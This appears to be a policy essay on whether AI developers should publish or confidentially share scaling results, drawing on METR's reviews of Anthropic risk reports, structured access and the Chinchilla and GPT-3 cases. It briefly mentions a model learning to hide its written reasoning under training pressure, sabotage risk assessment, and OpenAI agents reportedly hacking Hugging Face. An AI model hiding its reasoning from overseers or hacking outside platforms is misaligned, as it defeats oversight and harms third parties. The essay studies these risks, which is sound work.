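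Cotra's 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence is the fullest defence of the idea. As she describes it, anyone could see whatever an AI company's researchers can see, including training code, scaling curves and architecture designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers.

She draws on her experience preparing METR's Frontier Risk Report on several leading companies. METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of misalignment, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Progress figures wouldn't solve this problem. Many companies say, for example, that they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning,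 since a model might learn to hide what it is really doing. An outside reviewer might be able to check whether a company has kept to that by reading its training code, but couldn't tell from a loss curve.

This is a stronger case for revealing method details than anything Christiano or the earlier Kokotajlo offered, but it depends on the accompanying agreement. Plan A would prohibit rapid bursts of progress driven by automated research, and it considers it desirable for other companies and countries to catch up, so publishing a recipe would do much less harm. Without the agreement, the recipe would reach companies still free to race. Cotra herself says that total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and a large part of America's lead over China, and she expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Plan A gives something like it a 5 to 20 per cent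 chance of happening.

Most other calls for transparency focus more on progress figures. The experts Transformer consulted want companies to share benchmark results, internal forecasts, the results of attempts to make models misbehave, and projections of the risks over the coming months and years. A company could share all of this without revealing its architecture, data mixture or training settings.

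### Careless readers

Anything a developer publishes for regulators will also reach the careless companies that Wasil and colleagues worried about. Kokotajlo answers that the most dangerous rivals probably know already. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and he expects China's government to learn what American AI companies are doing whether or not the American public does. On this view, secrecy mainly keeps information from the people who might have intervened.

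The comparison is persuasive for states with good spies, but less so for a small company or a group working on open models, which is unlikely to have anything like Soviet intelligence. Such a group may still learn a good deal from investors and from staff who change jobs, though this news is often vague. It might hear that a leading company has found a better way to train models, but it would need a published recipe to learn the settings.

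Publishing scaling results matters most to overseers, who have to justify their decisions in public. They learn much less through rumours and other informal channels than AI companies do, and even true rumours are of limited use to them. A legislator who proposes a costly rule based on a rumour will lose the argument to a company that calls the rumour hype. A careless company can act on the same rumour at once because it needs nobody's agreement.

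Voluntary disclosure may pass information from careful companies to careless ones, the opposite of what is wanted, because a company that takes the dangers seriously is also more likely to volunteer the evidence. A legal duty to publish the same progress figures would at least bind the careless companies too, and it would show regulators how close those companies were to the frontier.

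## The case for telling only trusted parties

An overseer can often use a scaling result without the public seeing it. The European Commission's compute threshold, for instance, would work just as well if no competitor learned the efficiency figures behind it. Supporters of confidential disclosure therefore want developers to give overseers the evidence they need while keeping method details from rivals. They ask who should learn a result and on what terms, while people who argue for withholding or publishing mostly ask what a developer should release.

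### Controlling use and controlling knowledge

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use an AI system without giving them enough information to rebuild it. OpenAI did this with GPT-3. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received text back without getting a copy of the model. OpenAI could refuse some uses, watch for violations and withdraw a capability that proved harmful. Shevlane calls these use controls. He adds controls on modification and reproduction, because anyone who can retrain or copy a model can remove the use controls.

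He thought that choosing which information to release had limited use. It works for facts, since a country can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has without revealing where they are. But it works badly for instructions, because someone who knows enough to put a technology to good use usually knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it as published, but they could find a substitute for the missing code online and then use the chatbot fully.

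Progress figures are facts in this sense, and method details are instructions. A developer can tell a regulator its model's loss without revealing how it trained the model, but a partial description of the method is likely to be either useless or too revealing. Under structured access, a reviewer could instead check claims about a method through tests, without receiving the method itself. Suppose a developer claims that its algorithmic efficiency has tripled in a year. A reviewer could monitor the compute and the losses while the developer tests its old and new methods on small models of several sizes, and would not need to read the code. Shevlane suggested a similar arrangement for safety research, in which academics would examine the inner workings of a private model without receiving a copy of it.

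In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues aim to control knowledge instead of use. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example because it can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about the contents. Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which apply to a developer's loss figures as follows.

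| Part | What it provides | Example with loss figures |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | A regulator obtains an industry average without seeing any one company's loss |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the inputs | No company can deduce a competitor's loss from the average |
| Input verification | The recipient knows where the information came from | The figures come from real training logs |
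| Output verification | The recipient can check the processing | An auditor can confirm the calculation |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed rules alone | The regulator cannot pass the figures on without the companies' consent |

Trask and colleagues also explain why such rules are hard to enforce. The sender has no technical control over information once a recipient has a copy. It is also hard to share one fact alone. A driver's licence proves the holder's age only because it also shows a name and a photograph. Similarly, a regulator may believe a loss figure only after seeing the surrounding logs, which can contain the training settings. A developer can address both problems by showing everything to a trusted reviewer, but then someone has to oversee the reviewer.

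### Recipient, content, setting and terms

The developer first has to choose a recipient. Informing a regulator is useful because it can turn evidence into a rule or an order, but a developer may tell it as little as possible for the same reason. Developers may be more forthcoming with a government institute that tests models but doesn't punish companies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A non-profit evaluator can hire specialists and criticise both companies and governments, but it has no power to demand anything. Two rivals might also agree to exchange figures, for instance to check that neither is breaking a promise to slow down. Since secrecy is supposed to keep results from rivals, they would do better to send progress figures to an intermediary that told each of them only whether the other was keeping to the agreed pace.

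The results a recipient needs depend on the decision it has to make. A loss curve helps someone judge whether larger pretraining runs still bring worthwhile gains, if they know which text the developer measured it on. The growth in effective compute between two models indicates how large a step the developer has taken, and so how much reassurance the older model's safety record offers about the newer one. A forecast is useful soonest of the three. If a reviewer holds dated predictions of each new model's performance, repeated misses will show that the developer doesn't understand its own progress. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommended that Anthropic make more such predictions to reveal surprises.

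The developer can share all of these figures without handing over its architecture or training process. METR (2026) sorts company data into four categories of sensitivity and places both in the highest, together with release dates and internal incidents. Output from unreleased models is one category lower.

Reviewers who work on a company's own machines can read its logs without taking copies home, although they will still remember what they read. In August 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's premises, where they investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (METR, 2026).

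When a company shares material with an outside party, the recipient can restrict who sees it. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for its own staff. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model may see its output or know which company made it.

Cryptography can reduce the number of readers further. Suppose a regulator wants the average yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at three companies, whose private figures are 3, 5 and 10. Each company splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three pieces it holds and reports only that sum. The sums total 18, so the regulator learns that the average is 6 without anyone seeing another company's figure. This is a simple form of secure multi-party computation.

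With only two companies, the method would fail to protect output privacy, because once the regulator announced the average, each company could use its own figure to work out the other's. A company could also enter a false figure without the calculation detecting it, so somebody would still have to compare the figures with the logs. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs* noted in 2020 that the field lacked general-purpose software for such calculations. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) nevertheless expresses optimism that these tools could let small organisations audit information they cannot see.

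The parties also have to settle what the recipient may say afterwards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also gave each company a private report. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to METR. The public version states at the start that, except where noted, no company's redactions removed anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers therefore rely on METR's judgement, rather than a company's, of whether the missing passages matter.

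### Confidential reviews before November 2026

Anthropic first tried the arrangement on a large scale in the autumn of 2025. It had written a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, which it defined as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR compared the full text with the planned public version. Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. Its evidence included an estimate of how much effective compute had grown, which it left out of the public version.

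METR asked how Anthropic had calculated the estimate. Anthropic explained how it estimated the savings from better methods and told METR whether the model's final score on a coding benchmark agreed with a projection made early in reinforcement learning. METR still could not directly verify the estimate, but it supported the redaction because details of how Anthropic developed its models would plausibly help competitors. It also disclosed that the only redacted content that mattered to its assessment was this estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The public therefore learned that a scaling result had helped persuade the reviewers, but not how large the growth was.

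The exchange also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including one about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first described the pressure as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that many people could notice a false one. METR managed to interview only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

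In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR private information about how scale and training had changed between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic argued that the models were similar enough for the older one's good behaviour to be evidence about the newer one. METR disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), judging, partly because of the private information, that the changes were too large for it to draw strong assurance from Opus 4.5. The confidential information thus weakened Anthropic's safety argument, which would have been unlikely if METR had seen only the public text. However, METR rated the issue as minor and agreed that the overall risk was very low.

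That was also the only passage METR softened before publication, rewording it to reveal less about the changes in scale and training. METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on what it had removed. Readers can confirm that METR objected, but they can't judge how strong the objection was.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, raised the more important question of whether each new model might be speeding up work on the next. Anthropic's models had been improving steadily on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. With Mythos Preview, the rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, not to help from AI. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, but admitted that this was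 the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the advance were "research-sensitive". It gave external reviewers more detail.

In its accompanying risk report, Anthropic says it redacts passages that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful check on individual passages, but it doesn't tell outsiders whether the explanation for the jump was correct, and most of them wanted to know what caused the jump.

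In May 2026 METR published its least favourable verdict up to then, on a February risk report from Anthropic. The report had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The main evidence was a survey in which 16 employees assessed whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement with the survey questions, details of its follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review and some results from monitoring for signs of faster progress.

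The private material made the survey look worse. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so even if everyone chose it, the risk could still be nearly 50%. Employees also read on the form that Anthropic would use their answers to help decide whether a higher risk level applied. Anthropic had followed up with five people whose first answers implied more risk. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

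METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Reviewers of an unreleased model would have no such record. After seeing the confidential file, METR suggested that Anthropic report earlier indicators, namely scaling results such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the various inputs to AI research.

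### What officials can demand

METR saw all this because companies agreed to show it. Existing law gives officials some comparable evidence, though it doesn't single out scaling results. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can request technical documentation that includes a model's architecture, its number of parameters and the compute used to train it, and officials must protect trade secrets. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models. In the framework, they must estimate when they expect to build a model that reaches a higher tier of risk. That is close to a capability forecast, but a company can supply it without a loss curve. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular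 summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Neither the EU rules nor SB 53 requires a company to routinely report its loss, its gains in efficiency or its prediction for the next training run.

### Leaks

Recipients can easily pass information on, as Shevlane warned, and METR's experience shows that even a careful recipient can expose data by accident. In March 2026, attackers found a web application that a METR researcher had built with AI help. A flaw had silently disabled its login, and the attackers obtained a key for using public models and spent about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May, another group probed METR's systems, tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials and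 may have been looking for access to advanced models. During the same period, a bug in a public website left unpublished data accessible, including some sensitive model output that METR had put in the site's database by mistake.

METR believes that the attackers read none of the sensitive data. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and the logs contain no sign that the attackers had discovered it. There is also no evidence that anyone reached information on architectures or training, which METR restricts more tightly. The incidents are still a warning against giving scaling results to many regulators and institutes, few of which will have better defences than an organisation whose work depends on keeping such secrets. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and paid outside specialists for more simulated attacks.

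A reviewer adds less risk when more people already know the secret. By Conjecture's formula, if a thousand insiders know it and everyone is 99.9 per cent reliable, adding ten reviewers lowers the chance that everyone keeps it from 36.8 to 36.4 per cent. If only 30 people know and everyone is 99 per cent reliable, adding ten lowers the chance from 74 to 67 per cent. Anthropic made the redacted passages about Mythos Preview available to its technical employees generally, so a few outside readers probably added little risk. On-site review makes more sense for a secret that a company confines to a small team. However, the formula covers only the risk from people, and both of METR's incidents began with software.

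Sensible precautions against leaks also limit what some of the people who know most about the pace of AI development can say about it in public. METR trains new employees with mock questioning and warns them about less obvious slips, such as naming a meeting after a secret project or betting on a public prediction market when they may have inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR has no access to something can reveal information by elimination. Outside official communications, staff avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no laboratory is close to a given capability.

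### Dependence and expertise

A reviewer without legal powers sees only what the developer chooses to show. In the two reviews of early 2026, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it did not. METR accepted the veto because the process was still a pilot, and said it wanted future agreements to let the developer redact material but not block publication. A reviewer that expects to need access again also has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had been.

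METR's record counts against the simplest version of this worry. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026 but did not lose access, since METR's *Updates* (2026) list two further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that autumn. METR still has smaller ties to AI companies. A model developer had given it the stolen credits for free, and METR showed its account of the security incidents to several AI companies before publishing it, then made minor changes to the wording. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. That money can pay for staff and security, but not for access to a company's training logs.

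Shevlane suggested that someone other than the developer could decide who gets access, or that governments could regulate those decisions. For example, a law might let a regulator appoint the reviewer and set the list of evidence in advance. Having several reviewers work separately would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a friendly one. Reviewers can also publish their questions when they can't publish the answers, as METR did with its checklist in 2025.

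Access is of little use to a recipient who can't interpret the data. The recipient has to notice if a company has switched to an easier test text, or has assumed that an efficiency gain measured on small models would hold for large ones. Even METR, which specialises in this work, said in its May review that it lacked the expertise in fields such as cybersecurity to investigate one of Anthropic's central assumptions, that AI research would be automated no later than other dangerous kinds of research. A small government office could learn less from a complete set of training logs than a competitor would from a small part of them. The office could borrow specialists from an evaluator, or require every developer to report its losses on the same text and its efficiency against the same older model, so that its staff could at least compare developers' results directly.

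An overseer who learns something alarming in confidence also needs a way to act on it. A regulator may be able to issue an order, but a non-profit bound by a confidentiality agreement may only be able to say that it is worried. Before anyone sees the data, the parties could agree, for example, that if effective compute grows by more than a stated factor within six months, the overseer may publish the figure without asking the company.

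## How much a published result speeds up other developers

A developer that withholds a scaling result for safety assumes that rivals would gain a lot by reading it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined a similar assumption in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which considers when publishing AI research makes misuse of the technology more likely. OpenAI had recently held back its GPT-2 language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics had objected that computer security researchers routinely publish the flaws they find in software.

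Shevlane and Dafoe replied that this works for software because a company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to its users automatically. Many of the weaknesses that AI exploits can't be fixed this way. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which society can't easily give up.

For any publication, Shevlane and Dafoe suggested asking whether the people who might do harm would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether it helps them more than it helps those trying to stop them. Publication makes the most difference to groups in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who could use the knowledge but could not have discovered it, because the most capable groups don't need the paper and the least capable can't apply it. Which groups are in the zone depends on what the researchers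 release. An original insight matters most to strong groups that narrowly missed it, while code matters most to weaker groups that couldn't have written it.

### From misuse to faster development

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about deliberate misuse, though they thought their questions could also apply to careless users. The questions need some changes when the harm is that somebody builds powerful AI too soon.

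The developers to worry about are now companies with expert staff and large computing clusters. They would eventually find most results themselves, so the effect of a publication depends on how many months it saves them. If a rival would have found a recipe on its own after six months, publishing it can't bring any milestone forward by more than six months, leaving aside any further discoveries that follow from it. Whether a rival can use a result also depends heavily on its chips, because a recipe that takes 10^25 operations is of little use to a company that can run only 10^22.

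No one can issue a fix for faster development, so the benefits of publication go mainly to overseers, and those benefits depend on what the developer publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker, but knowing how large the explosion will be would help. Similarly, a training recipe is of little use to overseers, while a loss curve can help them prepare.

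They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to choose a norm, since otherwise five teams could each justify publishing by saying the other four were about to. But the effect of a single publication still depends on what the other teams would have done. One company withholding a result may delay development by only a few weeks, even if every company withholding it would cause a year's delay.

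### What the Chinchilla recipe was worth

For the Chinchilla recipe, a reader can calculate the saving in compute. By the 6ND formula, Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) used about 5.0 × 10^23 operations and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) used 5.9 × 10^23. Hoffmann and colleagues published these constants for the loss formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

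Putting in the two models gives the following.

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Suppose that a rival never learns the new recipe and keeps to the older rule, under which model size grows as C^0.73 and training data as C^0.27. If it starts from Gopher and multiplies the compute by k, it matches Chinchilla when

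0.052 k^(−0.248) + 0.251 k^(−0.076) = 0.247

The solution is k ≈ 7.7, which means a model with 1.24 trillion parameters trained on 520 billion tokens. Training it would take 6.6 times Chinchilla's compute. It would take this much because the older rule uses most of the extra compute to make the model larger, when Gopher's main weakness was its limited data. Under that rule, ten times the compute reduces the loss from limited data by only 16 per cent.

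However, the published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling*, the replication attempt, traced the problem to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, because they averaged the errors over the training runs when they should have added them up. The corrected fit is

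L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.3478 + 2085.4/D^0.3658

The same calculation now gives a much smaller advantage. The last column converts the saving into time by assuming the rival's training compute grows fourfold each year.

| Constants | Model that matches Chinchilla under the older rule | Compute, as a multiple of Chinchilla's | Time until the rival can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.24 trillion parameters, 520 billion tokens | 6.6 | 16 months |
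| Without the rounding | 1.0 trillion parameters, 480 billion tokens | 4.9 | 14 months |
| Corrected | 620 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 2.6 | 8 months |

The estimates differ so much because loss changes slowly with compute, so a small change in the predicted loss means a large change in the compute needed to reach it. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.057 lower than Gopher's with the published constants and 0.026 lower with the corrected ones. Rounding one exponent by 0.005 moved the answer from 4.9 to 6.6. Even the corrected constants are uncertain, because the replicators had only 240 data points. One constant, estimated at 2,085, has a standard error of about 1,300.

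The value of the recipe also depends on the reader's compute budget. A developer with a hundred times Gopher's compute who followed the older rule would train a model with 8 trillion parameters on only about 1 trillion tokens. According to the corrected fit, the developer could reach the same loss with less than a sixth of that compute by using Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The largest developers therefore have the most to gain from a recipe like this, unless they already have it.

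Other developers seem not to have had the corrected scaling result before DeepMind published it. In the 26 months between Kaplan and colleagues' paper and DeepMind's correction, several well-funded companies trained models on roughly 300 billion tokens each, including one with 530 billion parameters. By the corrected fit, that model used about three times the compute needed to reach its loss. Strong developers can evidently overlook a valuable result for a long time, and publishing an incorrect scaling law can slow down the developers who read it.

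A published scaling result can still help other developers even if it contains a mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues' faulty constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter. By the corrected fit, a rival that followed them at Chinchilla's compute budget would need only about 17 per cent more compute to match Chinchilla.

The replicators also found the unrounded constants in comments in the original paper's source files, and they read the unpublished losses from the colours of the points in a figure, to an accuracy of about 0.01. A developer that omits its constants but publishes a detailed plot of its training runs may therefore reveal the constants anyway.

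### How GPT-3's success spread

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier studied how other developers came to build models like GPT-3. He examined nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Meta, which set out to replicate GPT-3, published a model of about the same quality after 23 months.

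Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips for large language models, and lacked only the insight that these models are very useful and improve predictably with scale. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, he guesses that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward both companies' work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months.

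He could not tell how much of this came from the paper, from inside knowledge or from the publicity that followed. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after Irving arrived in October 2019, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Public excitement rose most sharply when people began posting examples of what they had done with the model, not when the paper appeared. Even if OpenAI had published nothing, selling access to GPT-3 would have set off some of the same race.

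The method details helped the leading companies less. Cottier estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, saves about 8 per cent of the compute needed to replicate it. EleutherAI, an independent research collective with far fewer resources, saved perhaps a month by copying those settings. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. For both groups, and for most others, the main obstacle was the cost of compute. Meta's final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because Meta had newer and more efficient chips.

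Publishing progress figures can speed up other developers, even without training settings. DeepMind and Google reacted to the news that GPT-3, a very large model, performed very well. That news was influential because it was surprising. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than people would have expected from trends in training compute. Every leading developer now knows that larger models tend to be better, so another result that fits the trend tells them much less. A result that departs sharply from the trend could still have an effect like GPT-3's.

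Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have discovered one or the other about six months later, again with an interval of one to 18 months. OpenAI did delay the GPT-3 paper by about four months, which a senior employee later dismissed because "it's months, it doesn't really count". On Cottier's central estimate, though, OpenAI could not have gained much more time than that by waiting longer, because another group would soon have published.

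Cottier also estimated that the Chinchilla recipe cuts the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3 by a factor of about three. Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants give the same result, but the corrected constants, which appeared two years after Cottier's study, lower the factor to 1.6. Wasil and colleagues suggested that the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of developers able to build powerful language models, but a 1.6-fold saving would bring in far fewer newcomers than a threefold one.

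### A trend without a method

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, which it announced in September 2024. It had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A chart in the announcement showed the model's score on a mathematics competition rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. The compute axes had no numbers, and OpenAI did not describe its algorithm.

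Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on unusual machine-learning problems, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though one that had not fully caught up.

DeepSeek already had an important part of the method, an algorithm called GRPO that its researchers had described earlier in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a program scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive values and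 less likely to produce those with negative values.

DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's chart that it was worth spending much more compute on this kind of training. The chart would then have been an idea hazard, because the general idea would have helped DeepSeek without any details of the method. Anyone who paid to use o1 could see that long reasoning helped, but customers could not measure whether the gains continued as training compute rose, which the chart showed. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how far its own work had progressed by September 2024, so the four months between OpenAI's announcement and DeepSeek's release can't show how much the announcement contributed.

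DeepSeek's paper gave rivals far more. They already knew from o1 that the approach worked, and they could already read about GRPO. The paper showed that a fairly simple version was enough and described approaches that DeepSeek had tried without success, which saved readers from repeating them. The training also used little compute by the standards of the field. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a version DeepSeek built on the way to R1. That was 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. A company that already had a strong pretrained model could easily try the method.

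### Meta's reinforcement-learning study

Khatri and colleagues did most of their own work at Meta, and in October 2025 they published something much closer to a full scaling law for reinforcement learning. If any paper deserves McCandlish's word "roadmap", it is this one. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods and fitted the results to the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

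R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B describes how steeply it improves.

The formula is useful because a short test can favour the method that does worse in a long run. Suppose two methods start from 20 per cent and have B = 1. One has a ceiling of 50 per cent and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 61 per cent but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 2,000 GPU-hours the first leads by 40 per cent to 36, but after 30,000 it trails by 49 per cent to 57. A developer that fits the formula to early results can predict this reversal without doing the long run.

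Khatri and colleagues tested such predictions. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, extended it to 100,000, and found that the later results followed it closely. They also reported which choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model reach it faster. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, for example, raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. A method that keeps chips busier, by having some continue generating answers while others update the model, mostly made training more efficient.

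Rivals could have found nearly all of these techniques elsewhere. Khatri and colleagues say that their recipe, ScaleRL, combines only existing methods. The precision fix came from the Chinese company MiniMax. Khatri and colleagues added a tested selection, which is the kind of help that creates an attention hazard, and a way to judge the next idea with less compute.

The leading companies probably needed this study least. OpenAI had already increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, which it could hardly have done without some way of predicting the results. Even at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, repeating the whole study would cost only about $2 million. That is trivial for OpenAI but too much for most universities and many small companies, which puts those universities and companies in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. Khatri and colleagues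 complain that progress had depended on large experiments that sidelined most academics. By March 2026 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University were citing the study in *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), their work on how to divide compute in reinforcement learning.

A smaller group without a large pretrained model can copy every setting in ScaleRL and still remain well behind. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover the study), model size mattered more than any other factor that Khatri and colleagues scaled. A much larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

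### What a four-month lag can show

Followers seem to be only a few months behind the leading developers, which suggests that secrecy does not protect the leaders well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Both estimates use a combined benchmark index.

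The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. An open model can also match a closed model's score without being as useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although they rate the open models of summer 2026 much more highly.

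A lag of this kind also can be measured only after the slower developer has caught up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. By then the best closed model scored 60 on the index used for that comparison, against 51 for GLM-5.2, and nobody could yet say how long open developers would take to close that gap.

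Epoch measures only the total lag between open developers and the leaders, so even a perfect measurement would leave secrecy's share unknown. Open developers would trail somewhat even if the leaders published everything, because they have less compute and need time to train their models. If these causes account for three and a half months of a four-month lag, secrecy adds only two weeks, and the leaders would have little reason to withhold results. But if these causes account for only one month, secrecy adds the other three and is responsible for most of the lag.

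If secrecy barely slows followers, the policy response depends on why. Followers may be finding the same results on their own, which a leader can do little to prevent. Or they may be learning the results from departing staff or training their models on the leaders' outputs, both of which a leader could reduce with better security. A follower that trains on those outputs may also match a model's score without learning the scaling result behind it.

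Past lags don't establish how much publishing a result speeds up other developers. Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3, whose method OpenAI had largely published. OpenAI kept its methods for GPT-4 and o1 secret, but open models matched GPT-4 after more than a year, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, and DeepSeek produced a rival to o1 in four months. Over those years, chips became cheaper and more companies had the money and staff to compete, which evidently mattered more than whether OpenAI published its settings.

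The lag also doesn't measure the effect that most worries people about capabilities hazards. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI shared all their methods with one another, each might improve faster, and dangerous systems might arrive sooner. But the lag would still be four months if open developers sped up by the same amount.

Checking what rivals already knew would be a better test. When a developer publishes a method it has kept secret for a year, an auditor with access to several companies could check how many were already using it and when they started. If most had found it within a few months, secrecy had delayed them very little, but if none had, the developer would have good evidence that secrecy had slowed them down.

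## Whether scaling results let outsiders foresee new capabilities

A scaling result helps overseers only if it helps them prepare for future capabilities. The approach to regulation that Caputo described, estimating a model's capabilities from the size of its training run, requires two predictions: the loss of a model that doesn't exist yet, and what a model with that loss will be able to do. Developers have predicted loss well since at least 2023, but they still can't reliably predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

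### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any results from the run itself. Its researchers trained much smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, b is a negative number that sets how fast the loss falls, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute OpenAI used. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss landed almost exactly on the curve.

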